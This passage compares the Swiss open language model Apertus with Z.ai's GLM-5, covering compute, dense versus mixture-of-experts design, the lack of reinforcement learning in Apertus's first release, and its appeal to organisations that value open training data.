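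Apertus is evidence that computing power alone doesn't produce a competitive model. Its pretraining used about as many FLOPs as Z.ai's GLM-5, which came out five months later and was far more capable. Some of the difference comes from design, because Apertus uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, while GLM-5 uses 40 billion of 744 billion. This let Z.ai train a much larger model with about the same compute. The first release of Apertus also lacked the reinforcement learning that makes reasoning models good at mathematics and programming.

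The Swiss team had other aims, though. A bank or public office that worries about copyright can check what data Apertus was trained on, which it can't do with GLM-5, and researchers can study every stage of the training. Swisscom, the main Swiss telecoms company, offers the model to businesses on its own servers. Few people would choose it as a general assistant when better ones are free, so its users will probably remain mostly organisations that value openness more than performance.
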